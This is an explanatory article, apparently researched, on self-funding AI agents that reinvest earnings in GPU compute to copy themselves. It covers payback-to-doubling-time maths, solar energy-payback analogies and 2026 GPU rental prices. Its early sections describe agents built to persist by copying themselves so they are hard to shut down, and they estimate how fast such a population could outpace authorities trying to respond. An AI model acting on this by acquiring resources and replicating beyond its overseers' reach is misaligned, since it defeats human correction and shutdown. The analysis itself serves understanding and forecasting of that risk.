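# Payback period and doubling time of AI agents that reinvest their earnings in compute

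## What is a self-funding AI agent, and what counts as a copy?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. On its own, the model only continues text, producing one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. A much smaller program around the model, called a harness, gives it a goal, opens the web pages or runs the code that the model's output calls for, and feeds the results back as new text. This cycle repeats until the task is complete. Coding assistants work this way, and so do agents that answer a shop's email.

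The harness runs on almost any computer. The model needs much more computing power, because the hardware has to process billions of stored numbers, called parameters, for every token. Data centres do this on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform thousands of simple calculations at once. Ordinary electronics can also run a model, but very slowly. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) describes a test in which the AI company Anthropic ran a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes and got 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a thousand tokens, or a page or two of text, take 43 minutes. An agent that works for pay therefore needs GPUs. It can rent them, own them, or buy tokens from a company that runs the model on its own GPUs.

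Normally a person or a company pays that bill. A self-funding agent pays it out of its own earnings. It does a job for a customer, pays for the compute the job used, and keeps what is left. When it has saved enough, it can pay for more compute and start a second agent there, which then does the same. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for a blockchain-based market among agents, describes the earning and paying as a closed loop that needs no human to handle the money. The agent grows like a business that opens new branches out of profit, except that a new agent needs only compute and a copy of some files, with no staff to recruit and train.

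### The self-sovereign agent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the idea a formal definition. A self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without needing people to take part. It has four properties:

- **Operational independence:** it performs tasks without real-time human oversight.
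- **Resource autonomy:** it obtains, manages and spends enough money or compute credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, which makes it hard for any single party to shut down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it changes its behaviour, strategies or tools when conditions change.

A system can have some of these without the others, and Qu and colleagues describe four successive levels: a tool-using agent with a human sponsor, an agent that funds itself, one that also replicates, and one that also modifies itself. Only self-funding and replication are essential to the speed of growth. An agent could fund and copy itself while a person approved every step, and the growth calculation would be the same as long as the approvals came promptly.

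Two inequalities define the middle rungs. An agent breaks even when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost, which Qu and colleagues divide into model use, outside tools, cloud servers, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. A lineage of agents persists when new instances come online faster than old ones are shut down. These conditions determine whether an agent survives and whether its lineage continues, but working out how fast the lineage grows also requires knowing how much cash a new copy takes and how long an agent needs to accumulate that much surplus.

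In the March 2026 version, Qu and colleagues illustrate the loop with a diagram in which an agent earns $5 from work such as designing a poster and pays $0.75 in running costs, leaving $4.25, or 85% of revenue. The figures are hypothetical and have no unit of time. If a new copy cost $500, a surplus of $4.25 an hour would pay for it in about five days, while a surplus of $4.25 a day would take about four months. In the April 2026 text, Qu and colleagues find limited evidence so far that agents can support themselves over long periods in realistic conditions.

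### Automaton, an attempt to build the loop

In February 2026 the engineer Sigil Wen drew wide attention with Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software meant to do all of this. Each automaton starts with a digital wallet and an instruction from its creator. It then runs in a loop in which the model receives a summary of its situation, including its credit balance, chooses an action, and gets the result.

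The balance also determines how the software runs. With plenty of credit, it uses leading commercial models. As credit falls, it switches to a cheaper model, runs its scheduled checks less often and drops tasks that can wait. If credit falls further, it cuts model use to a minimum and looks for any source of revenue. At zero, it stops. An automaton that does well can start a new virtual server, put money in a new agent's wallet, write its opening instruction and leave it to run. Every new agent receives its parent's fixed rules, which rank avoiding harm above staying in operation.

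The automatons' earnings are poorly documented, although their design is well documented. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines*, an investment newsletter, quotes the project's website as claiming, without giving an amount, that the first automaton "is earning". TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview, reports that Wen was deliberately vague about which ways of making money worked, arguing that a successful agent would not reveal its advantage. He expected most automatons to fail and a few to do very well.

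Wen's concrete figures were about spending. He was loading server credit himself, $1,000 at a time, and the agents were using it up within minutes. He was therefore subsidizing them, which is the opposite of the self-funding loop, though some automatons could still have made a profit. Wen also spoke of thousands of automatons running. Since anyone can download the software and start one, that number may reflect human curiosity more than reinvested earnings.

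Three days after Wen's announcement, Christopher (2026) wrote in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that it was "yet to be verified" whether the project's own compute marketplace could deliver at any meaningful scale. He also reported an objection from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. Another agent's unverified account of its own finances, *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned* (samiopenlife, 2026), gives the result in its title.

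### Three things called a copy

People use the word "copy" for at least three things. "Thousands of agents" could therefore mean thousands of servers or thousands of small prepaid accounts, which grow in quite different ways.

The cheapest kind of copy is another stream of work on a GPU that somebody has already paid for. To produce a token, a GPU has to fetch the model's parameters from its memory, and for a single conversation this takes far longer than the calculation. A server can therefore use batching, which produces a token for each of many requests every time the parameters are fetched. Suppose a server that costs $3 an hour produces 50 tokens a second for one stream, or 45 tokens a second for each of twenty streams at once. With twenty streams, its total output is 900 tokens a second, and the cost of a million tokens falls from about $17 to about 93 cents. (These speeds are invented;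 real ones depend on the model and the chip.) Each extra stream up to the twentieth is nearly free. But each stream also uses some memory for the text it has handled so far, and eventually the GPU runs out of either memory or capacity for calculation. After that, another stream has to wait, or it slows the others down.

A copy can also be another GPU or server. Each one costs money and adds capacity. To make this kind of copy, the agent needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, because a company that keeps its model private doesn't let others run it on their own hardware.

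A copy can also be just another account that buys tokens from a model provider. Most of Automaton's offspring are of this kind. Each has a wallet and a small virtual server, and the model runs on someone else's GPUs. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a hypothetical example. Agent A earns $40 for building a web page and spends $30 on tokens to do it. It is instructed to start a copy once its balance passes $150 and to give that copy $50. With a surplus of $10 a job, five jobs pay for one copy. Real agents of this kind can spend very little. On the platform build or die, where agents stop when they cannot pay, the eight biggest spenders had spent a lifetime total of $51.73, according to build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026). That is about $6.50 each, enough to rent a data-centre GPU for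 a few hours. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) bought an article from an agent that estimated its own running costs at between a few tens of cents and a few dollars a day.

### Why the GPU is the better unit

From here on, a copy means one more earning unit of the agent together with the compute it runs on, which is one GPU in the worked examples. A GPU has a market price and a limit on how much work it can do in an hour, and every token an account buys uses some of a GPU's time. Accounts are a poor measure of growth because their price is arbitrary. Agent A gives each account $50, but it could give each $25 and have twice as many for the same money, without doing more work or using more compute. The number of streams is also a poor measure, because it can jump from one to twenty in an afternoon at almost no cost and then stay there until somebody pays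 for another server. A hundred copies as defined here might be a couple of thousand agents in the everyday sense, all working at once.

Counting one GPU per copy is a simplification when the model is large. The parameters have to sit in GPU memory while the model runs, because fetching them from a disk for every token would be far too slow. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 400 gigabytes, and an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, holds 80. Five H100s would hold the parameters but leave no memory for the computation, so in practice an operator would use a standard server of eight. The smallest possible copy then costs eight times as much as one GPU. If each GPU still brings in the same amount, the copy also earns eight times as much, and its payback period hardly changes. But it is harder to start growing, because a single agent has to save up for a whole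 server first.

### Revenue, utilisation, rent, margin and capital

An agent that rents one GPU might earn $5 for every hour the GPU spends on customers' jobs (the figures here are round numbers, not current prices). This revenue per GPU-hour depends heavily on batching, because a GPU that handles one small job at a time can be busy all day and still earn very little. There are also gaps between jobs. If the GPU does paid work 80% of the time, which is its utilisation, average revenue is $4 an hour. The rent is $3 an hour whether the GPU is busy or idle, so the hourly margin is $1.

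To start a second copy, the agent needs cash up front, called the capital per copy. If the cloud company requires a week's rent in advance and there are no other costs, the capital per copy is $504. At a margin of $1 an hour, the first copy earns that in 504 hours, or three weeks, which is the payback period. An agent that buys its hardware pays no rent, so its margin is larger, but its capital includes the price of the machine.

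The margin is a small difference between two larger numbers, so the payback period is sensitive to small changes in either. If utilisation falls from 80% to 70%, the margin halves to 50 cents and the payback period doubles to six weeks. At 60%, the agent only covers its rent and never starts a copy. Payback also takes longer if the agent doesn't keep its whole surplus. Qu and colleagues describe one arrangement in which each agent passes part of its surplus to its developer, as a kind of tax. If the developer took a fifth of the margin at 80% utilisation, the agent would have 80 cents an hour left for growth, and the payback period would rise from three weeks to nearly four.

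In the simplest model, the number of copies doubles in about 0.69 of a payback period, which here is roughly two weeks. This doubling time determines whether a small population of such agents stays small for years or only for weeks. Suppose there are ten copies, and the cloud companies or authorities who might want to act need six months to notice them and agree on what to do. By then there would be 14 copies if the population doubles once a year, but about 82,000 if it doubles every two weeks. The larger figure relies on the strong assumption that customers, prices and the supply of GPUs hold steady through thirteen doublings.

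## How does a payback period turn into a doubling time?

A large group of copies with a three-week payback period doubles in less than three weeks, because the copies it buys along the way start earning too. We can work out how much less by starting with how many copies the group can buy with one hour's earnings.

Suppose that N copies are running, that each has an hourly margin of m dollars, and that all the profit goes into a common fund. In an hour the fund receives mN dollars. A new copy costs K dollars, so the fund pays for mN/K new copies an hour. If N is large enough that fractions of a copy don't matter, the population grows at the rate

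dN/dt = (m/K) N

where dN/dt is the number of copies added per hour. The growth rate r is m/K, each copy's contribution to that number. The payback period T is K/m, so r is simply 1/T.

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. A population that starts with N₀ copies has, after a time t,

N(t) = N₀ e^(t/T)

copies, where e is about 2.718. In one payback period the population therefore grows by a factor of 2.7. It has doubled when e^(t/T) equals 2, which happens at t = T ln 2, or about 0.69 T (ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is 0.693).

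Suppose a new copy costs $1,000 and each copy nets $2 an hour. The payback period is 500 hours, or 20.8 days, and the doubling time is 347 hours, or 14.4 days. The growth rate is 0.2% an hour, or 4.8% a day. Dividing 70 by the daily percentage, the rule of thumb for compound interest, gives a doubling time of about 14.6 days.

### Growing one copy at a time

Agents can only add whole copies, so doubling takes longer when the population is small. A single agent has to save the whole $1,000, which takes the full payback period, T. Two copies save it in half that time, and N copies save it in T/N. Going from two copies to four takes T/2 + T/3, or 0.83 T, and going from four to eight takes T/4 + T/5 + T/6 + T/7, or 0.76 T.

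| Growth in copies | Time in payback periods | Days in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.00 | 20.8 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.83 | 17.4 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.76 | 15.8 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.73 | 15.1 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.71 | 14.8 |
| Very large populations | 0.69 | 14.4 |

The first doubling is the slowest because money earns nothing until there is enough of it to buy a copy. A lone agent's first dollar sits in the fund for nearly three weeks. A thousand copies earn enough to buy another every half hour, so they reinvest each dollar almost as soon as they earn it.

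The total time lost this way is small. A lineage that starts from one copy never falls more than 0.58 T behind the smooth formula (12 days in the example), however large the population becomes. More than half of that delay comes in the first doubling. Early growth is still a misleading guide to later growth, because the population only doubles in the first three weeks but later multiplies by 2.7 in the same time.

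The common fund is a stronger assumption than it looks, because agents with separate wallets, like Automaton's, might each save up for their own offspring. The first copy would then buy a second after 500 hours, and both would start again with empty wallets. After another 500 hours each could buy one more, making four. The doubling time stays at the payback period, T, however large the population gets, because each agent's earnings sit idle until they cover the price of a copy. Separate wallets are like a bank account that pays 100% interest once per period, while a common fund is like one that pays the same rate continuously. After ten payback periods, or about seven months in the example, separate wallets would have produced 1,024 copies and a common fund about 12,400.

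The doubling time is 0.69 times the payback period if copies pool their money or can lend it to each other. If they save separately, the doubling time equals the payback period.

### Partial reinvestment

If a developer takes a cut and the agents reinvest only a share s of their profit, the fund receives smN dollars an hour, and the growth rate becomes

r = sm/K = s/T

If the agent reinvests a share s of its profit, the doubling time is 0.69 T/s, where T is the payback period. In the example, the doubling time rises from 14.4 days to 18.1 if the developer takes a fifth of the profit, and to 28.9 if the developer takes half. Corporate finance uses the same formula for a company that neither borrows nor issues shares, whose sustainable growth rate is its return on equity multiplied by the share of earnings it retains.

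These differences compound. Ten copies become about 1,215 after 100 days if they reinvest everything, but 110 if they reinvest half. A developer who takes a larger share of the profit can end up with less money. Taking half the profit gives a larger income at first than taking a fifth, but the population that reinvests four fifths grows faster, and after 64 days a fifth of its profit exceeds half of the other population's.

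Some copies might also reinvest everything while others reinvest nothing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a similar population. Its unit, the AI instance, is a fixed quantity of compute, much like a copy here, and can either put all its resources into replication or provide a service to people. With such a mix, s in the growth formula could be the share of copies that reinvest, as long as new copies divide between the two behaviours in the same proportion as the old ones.

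If new copies instead behave as their parents did, s rises over time. Suppose five of ten copies reinvest everything and the other five hand all their profit to their owners. After 100 days in the example, the five reinvesting copies have grown to about 608, while there are still only five of the others. The average reinvested share has risen from 50% to 99%, and the doubling time of the whole population has fallen from about four weeks to about two. A growth forecast based on how much agents reinvest today could therefore be too low, even if no agent changes its behaviour.

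### Payback, profit and growth

Accountants have good reasons to distrust the payback period, which ignores everything a project earns after it has recovered its cost. Rappaport (1965), in *Discounted Payback Period*, compared two projects that each cost $100,000. One brings in $25,000 a year for five years and the other $20,000 a year for ten. The five-year project pays back after four years instead of five, but its total profit is only $25,000, against $100,000 for the ten-year project. A manager who chose by payback alone would pick the worse investment.

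Payback also treats a dollar in three years as equal to a dollar today. Another of Rappaport's projects recovers its cost in three years by the ordinary calculation, but if the company could have earned 15% a year elsewhere, the project takes five years to catch up with that alternative. Companies still used payback despite these flaws. Rappaport cites a survey of 346 manufacturers in which it was the most common financial measure for capital projects. A few years later, *Some New Views on the Payback Period and Capital Budgeting Decisions* reported that most writers on the subject dismissed payback as worthless, but businesspeople kept using it.

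One of their reasons was liquidity, meaning how soon the cash is available again. Liquidity limits the growth of a self-funding agent, because an agent that can't borrow can't spend next year's profit on a copy today. A larger copy that costs $10,000 and makes a profit of $10 an hour would earn five times as much as the $1,000 copy, but its payback period would be 1,000 hours instead of 500, so a population of such copies would take twice as long to double. The same $10,000 would buy ten small copies, which together would make a profit of $20 an hour.

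A copy's earnings long after payback contribute relatively little to growth, because most copies in a fast-growing population are young. With a common fund and full reinvestment, about 63% of the copies at any moment have been running for less than one payback period, so they haven't yet paid for themselves, and only 5% have been running for more than three. The population still grows because the money from all the copies is spent on new ones as it comes in.

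Payback can still give the wrong ranking if copies wear out soon after they have paid for themselves. Rappaport, citing Gordon's *The Payoff Period and the Rate of Profit* (1955), notes that one divided by the payback period is a reasonable estimate of a project's annual rate of return if earnings are fairly stable and the project lasts at least twice its payback period. The estimate is rough even when the project lasts exactly twice its payback period. For Rappaport's ten-year project, which is at that limit, it gives 20% a year, while the actual return is about 15%. For the five-year project, it gives 25%, while the actual return is about 8%. If each project could spend its income on more projects of the same kind, the ten-year kind would multiply faster, despite its longer payback. The growth rate, the rate of return and 1/T are the same only when copies last for many payback periods.

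### The same limit in solar and wind power

Energy researchers use this reasoning for power plants, with energy in place of money. A solar panel's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so it pays back in ten days. If panels had to supply all the energy for making new panels, their number could not grow at a rate faster than 1/T, where T is the energy payback time, however cheap everything else was.

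Real panels pay back much more slowly. In *Re-assessment of net energy production and greenhouse gas emissions avoidance*, Louwen, van Sark and colleagues (2016) reviewed 40 studies of silicon panels and found that energy payback time fell from around five years in 1992 to about one year. With a five-year payback, panels can supply the energy for growth of only about 20% a year. But installed solar capacity grew by an average of 45% a year between 1975 and 2015, so for a time the industry used more energy than its panels delivered. In their more realistic scenario for panel performance, Louwen and colleagues estimate that the industry had made up the cumulative deficit by about 2011.

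Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010), in *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, call the limit the critical growth rate. At this rate, a growing group of plants yields no new energy for anyone else, even though every plant in it can be a good investment. Similarly, if a population of agents reinvests everything it earns, the owner never receives any cash even though each copy is profitable.

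Solar power got past the critical rate by drawing on energy from other sources, and agents could do the same with other people's money. A population can finance growth of at most 1/T from its own earnings, but investors who saw a three-week payback might well want to put in more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about robots that earn enough to pay for more robots. It treats self-financed growth as a soft lower bound and suggests that even at that rate the robot population might double within months. A population of agents that grows faster than s/T must be getting money from somewhere else, as Automaton's agents did when Wen loaded their credit.

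#### From energy payback to doubling time

*Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure* (Kessides and Wade, 2010) calculates doubling times for power systems that use part of their output to build more plants. This part, called the plowback fraction, corresponds to s. The formula also accounts for construction time and the retirement of old plants. If construction is instant and plants last forever, the growth rate reduces to the plowback fraction divided by the payback time, which is again s/T.

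Kessides and Wade's results also show how much the simple formula can understate the doubling time. Using Japanese data from 2002 or earlier, they estimate the energy payback time of wind power at 3.39 years. With a plowback fraction of 20%, the simple formula gives a doubling time of 11.7 years, but they get 28.5 years because they assume that a turbine takes a year to build and lasts for 30 years. More than half of the reinvested energy then goes into replacing old turbines. With newer data, the payback time is about one year and their doubling time falls to 4.8 years, compared with 3.4 years by the simple formula. The gap narrows because a turbine now lasts for about 30 payback periods instead of nine.

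Doubling time also depends on when the costs are due. Kessides and Wade (2011), in *Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners*, compare coal and wind using the same old data, in which each delivers six times as much energy over its lifetime as it takes to build and run. Most of the energy input for wind comes before the turbine produces anything, while most of the input for coal comes later, in mining and transport. As a result, at 20% plowback, coal capacity doubles in 1.3 years and wind capacity in 28.5. Buying GPUs puts most of an agent's hardware costs up front, as with wind, while renting spreads them over the time the GPUs are in use, as with coal.

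The LessWrong post also warns against leaving things out of K. It describes an unbuilt solar power system that is light, short-lived and designed to reproduce fast. One version, with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, would take 10.4 days to repay the energy used to make it. By the 0.69 rule, it would double in about a week. Including the energy for building the factories and machines that make the system raises the doubling time to 13 days, and manufacturing and construction delays raise it to 16. For an agent, K has to include everything that a new copy needs before it can earn. Omitting a setup cost makes the calculated doubling time too short by the same proportion as it makes K too small.

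The comparison with solar panels is limited because a large population of agents can change what customers will pay, and therefore each agent's margin. The number of panels doesn't affect how much energy each one produces.

### Assumptions

The basic model holds only under these conditions:

- Every copy earns the same margin, and goes on earning it as the population grows. Copies that sell the same service would in practice compete with each other and drive prices down.
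- A new copy always costs the same. Panels became easier to make as the industry grew: Louwen and colleagues found that the energy needed to make them fell by 12 or 13% with each doubling of installed capacity. A shortage of GPUs would have the opposite effect.
- A new copy starts earning as soon as the agent pays for it, with no launch delay.
- No copy ever fails, loses its account or shuts down.
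- The hardware never wears out or becomes obsolete.
- Customers will buy all the work that the copies can do.

Falling hardware prices could make growth faster than the model predicts, but nearly every other departure from these conditions makes it slower. The least realistic condition is unlimited demand. By the smooth formula, a single $1,000 copy with a margin of $2 an hour would turn into about 40 million copies within a year, with a combined profit of about $700 billion a year. The doubling time of 14.4 days therefore holds only as long as the margin and the price of a copy stay the same.

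## What does an hour of compute cost at the end of 2026?

In October 2026, an hour on a rented Nvidia H100 cost between $2.74 and $4.50, depending on the measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 on 16 October and a median advertised rate of $3.53 for the same week. The cloud company Nebius introduced a list price of $4.50 on 1 October, according to a customer notice described in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). An agent whose GPU brought in an average of $4 an hour would make $1.26 an hour after rent at the lowest of these prices and lose $0.50 at the highest.

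### Ways to rent a GPU

Agents can rent GPUs from general cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, or from neoclouds, which are firms like Nebius that mainly rent out GPUs. An on-demand customer starts a machine when it needs one, pays by the hour and can stop at any time. Spot rental is normally cheaper because the provider can take the machine back at short notice, though market reports also use "spot" loosely for any rental without a long contract. A contract customer commits to a number of GPUs for a fixed term, often a year, and owes the rent whether or not it uses them.

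Contracts make up most of the market by value. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports in *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) that most large neoclouds want a commitment of at least a year and prefer two or three. AI laboratories sign for four or five years and take tens of thousands of GPUs at once.

Even a one-year contract would be difficult for an agent with little cash. Customers typically pay 25% of the rent in advance, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. At $2.35 an hour, the one-year price in March 2026, the advance payment for a single H100 is about $5,150. A week's rent in advance at $2.74 an hour is only about $460. An agent that wants to add copies quickly might prefer the higher hourly price, because the up-front payment adds to the capital each copy needs. Under the one-year contract, the agent would also owe the remaining 75% of the rent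 even if it lost its customers.

A contract is not always cheaper per hour than renting on demand. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some companies were willing to pay more than the current on-demand rate to be sure of having GPUs later.

### Advertised rates and actual rents

On-demand providers usually keep their prices fixed for a long time, so when demand rises, their machines fill up before the price changes. By February 2026, SemiAnalysis found on-demand H100s sold out. They were still sold out in April, so list prices were of little use to new customers.

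SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index for the H100, a weighted mean of prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces, combined with its own surveys. The index was $2.84 in October 2025 and $2.80 in March 2026. The price of one-year contracts rose 38% over the same months, so the composite did not reflect the start of the shortage.

Large customers also negotiate unpublished prices. Interfax's *Platts начнет публиковать индикаторы стоимости вычислительных мощностей для ИИ*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the great majority of compute deals are private. In December Platts, a price-reporting agency best known for oil and gas, launched daily assessments of compute prices. According to its owner, S&P Global Energy, they cover four Nvidia chips in the United States, with separate prices for on-demand and interruptible rental. Platts collects the data from neoclouds and so far covers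 only short-term prices, so the prices in long-term contracts remain hard to find.

The two October figures for the H100 differ partly because the $2.74 index covers completed rentals from neoclouds, with more weight on high-volume ones, while the $3.53 median comes from 36 advertised rates at 34 providers. EconoTimes warns against comparing them directly, and the 29% gap is not a discount that any customer could get by asking.

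A lone agent would be one of a provider's smallest customers and would probably pay close to the advertised rate. The worked examples use $2.74 because customers actually paid it, but it is a favourable rate for a population just starting out. A few hundred copies renting together would have a better chance of getting that rate.

### H100 rents since 2023

SemiAnalysis surveys more than a hundred buyers and sellers each month and reports the range that contains the middle half of prices. For a one-year H100 contract, the range was $2.70–$3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. It fell to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025, with a midpoint of $1.70. By March 2026 it had risen to $2.00–$2.70, with a midpoint of $2.35, and in April the lower end reached $2.10.

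Other firms also recorded a rise. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports, using figures from the data company Silicon Data, that H100 rents rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by early August. Asianet Newsable cites an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from another price tracker, Ornn, and found that H100 rents rose 35% from January. The most recent dollar figure is for 28 November, when EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the "implied" rental price at $2.95, without naming the index.

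Combining these numbers into one chart would be misleading because they come from different indexes. For example, Silicon Data put the rent for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, at just under $5 an hour in January. Ornn's index was at $2.31 in early March and $4.95 in late April, according to the investor Tunguz. Joined together, these figures would show rents falling by half and then doubling, but the apparent fall comes only from switching indexes. SemiAnalysis' B200 index, in a table dated April, stood at $3.68.

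### Rents for newer chips

The H100 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 belong to the next one, Blackwell. EconoTimes' late-November figures were $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. Nebius's on-demand prices from 1 October are $8.50 and $9.50, up from $7.15 and $7.85. By either measure, a Blackwell GPU costs roughly two to four times as much to rent as an H100.

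The figures for the H200, an H100 with more memory, are less consistent. Nebius charges $5.40, only 20% more than for the H100. EconoTimes' implied price was $6.88, more than twice its H100 figure, after rising 14.7% in one week. Such a sharp rise suggests the price may depend on a small number of deals.

A GPU that is cheaper to rent can cost more per token. In a later article, SemiAnalysis claims that Blackwell chips running leading models now produce 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier. Some of that improvement presumably came from better software, which may help older chips too. But a B200 that costs 3.2 times as much as an H100 is cheaper per token as long as it produces more than 3.2 times as many tokens. The H100 is still a convenient unit for a small agent, because it is cheap to rent by the hour and has the longest record of prices.

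### Why rents rose in 2026

Before late 2025, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling. Nvidia was shipping Blackwell chips that could do the same work at a much lower cost, and financial analysts criticised cloud companies for assuming their GPUs would stay useful for six years. According to SemiAnalysis, demand, a shortage of memory chips and the behaviour of existing customers together pushed rents up instead.

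The most visible new demand came from agents, because each task takes many calls to a model and a company may have hundreds of agents working at once. Image and video generators also added demand, and open-weight models gave more companies a reason to rent GPUs themselves. Anthropic's annualised revenue, which depends largely on people using its models for tasks like programming, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion about a quarter later.

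Meanwhile, in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for DDR5, the standard memory in servers, were heading towards five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. New data-centre projects looked less profitable, and some operators delayed or abandoned them, which kept GPUs off the rental market.

Existing customers then made the shortage worse. Those with on-demand machines kept them running because they might not get them back. AI laboratories renewed contracts on old H100s, sometimes at the rate they had agreed two or three years before. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Spot rental was no longer a bargain, as some customers were trying to get B200s from Amazon at $14 an hour.

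SemiAnalysis expected higher prices to have little effect on demand, because it estimated that AI tools were worth five to ten times what they cost. That estimate deserves some caution because the firm sells GPU price data, arranges rentals, and was itself spending on Anthropic's models at an annual rate that reached $10.95 million. Its account of the rise in rents has better support. Silicon Data and Ornn also recorded increases, and rents rose in China, a separate market. The Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* attributes the rise there mainly to the growing use of AI models. The highest H100 rent in the region reached 14.76 yuan an hour, or about $2.20 at the late November exchange rate.

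More efficient models may also help explain why old chips in particular kept their value. iXBT suggests that these models can do more on the same hardware, which keeps older GPUs useful for longer and encourages people to use AI more. Tunguz found that B200 price jumps tended to come around major model releases, but these releases are so frequent that some would fall near a price jump by chance.

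#### Signs of weakness in November

Some rental prices began to fall late in the year. SpaceX, which had become a large provider of compute, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell GPUs on short terms from $15.00–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%：报告称马斯克 SpaceX 降价出租 AI 算力* (2026), a Chinese news report on a SemiAnalysis note of 25 November.

NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, citing The Information, reports that one executive saw multi-year rents for some advanced chips fall by 30 to 40% in a few weeks. The head of another company had just agreed to three-to-five-year leases at rates up to 20% below October's average. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

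The price indices moved much less. Ornn's on-demand B200 price fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, but EconoTimes' B200 figure rose 4.7% in the week to 28 November. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* reported that by 3 December SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn all described rents as relatively stable. Their data come mostly from neoclouds, so they could miss changes at the largest cloud companies.

SpaceX's cut may also reflect its earlier prices more than the market. New Street Research, cited in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), thinks the company was bringing small customers closer to the rates that large ones already paid. Even after the cut, its price was higher than Nebius's October list price. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting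 cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. If he is right, compute is getting cheaper for small agents.

### The price of owning the hardware

The H100s in most data-centre servers come fixed in groups of eight on a single board. Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index* lists a new board at $179,000, or about $22,400 per GPU. To run, the board also needs CPUs, memory, storage, power supplies and a case. A complete new server has a median asking price of $324,438, or $40,555 per GPU, so an agent's owner who budgeted only for the board would be short by about 45% of the server's price.

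A new server with eight B300s costs $544,280, or $68,035 per GPU, though advertised prices range from $399,999 to $682,000. A refurbished H100 server is cheaper, at $246,000, or $30,750 per GPU.

These are asking prices, and buyers may pay less. Hashrate Index belongs to Luxor, which sells computing hardware, so an independent check would be useful. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* gives one quote of 3.4 million yuan (about $510,000) for a complete H100 server in China. This is weak evidence for US server prices, because SMM cautions that a single quote can't represent the market and US export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips in China.

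An owner also has to pay for electricity, space and cooling. An eight-GPU H100 server uses about 10 kilowatts at full load, or 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. If electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that is 13 cents an hour for each GPU. If a data centre charges $200 a month per kilowatt for space and cooling, that adds 36 cents, for a total of about 50 cents an hour. Both prices are assumptions, and real ones vary greatly from place to place.

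Blackwell systems use more power. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts of data-centre capacity with about 24,000 GB300s, which are B300-generation GPUs in a large connected system. That is 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, which costs about 78 cents an hour at the same assumed prices.

### Paying by the token

The hourly cost of an agent that buys tokens is the number of tokens it uses in an hour multiplied by the price per token. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis was paying an average of about $5 per million tokens for its AI tools, mainly Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. At that price, an agent that uses 200,000 tokens an hour costs $1 an hour to run, and one that uses a million costs $5.

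An agent can use a million tokens on a single task, because the harness normally sends the model the whole history of the task at each step, and the provider charges for the text the model reads as well as the text it writes. A task with 50 steps and an average history of 20,000 tokens uses a million tokens for reading alone. Providers usually charge less for reading than for writing, and even less for reading text the model has recently processed. The $5 average combines these rates, so an agent with a different mix of reading and writing would pay a different amount.

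Token prices fell over the year while GPU rents rose, as Phillips (2026) describes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. This is possible because a provider's cost per token is the GPU's hourly cost divided by the tokens it produces in an hour. If the rent rises 40% while better chips and software double the output, each token costs 30% less to produce. Customers' total bills can still rise if their agents use more tokens, as Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* found at Indian companies, whose agents run all the time.

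The same division gives the cost of running an open-weight model on a rented GPU. At the invented speed of 900 tokens a second from the batching example, a GPU produces 3.24 million tokens an hour. If it rents for $2.74 an hour, a million tokens cost 85 cents. If it were busy only 10% of the time, a million tokens would cost $8.46.

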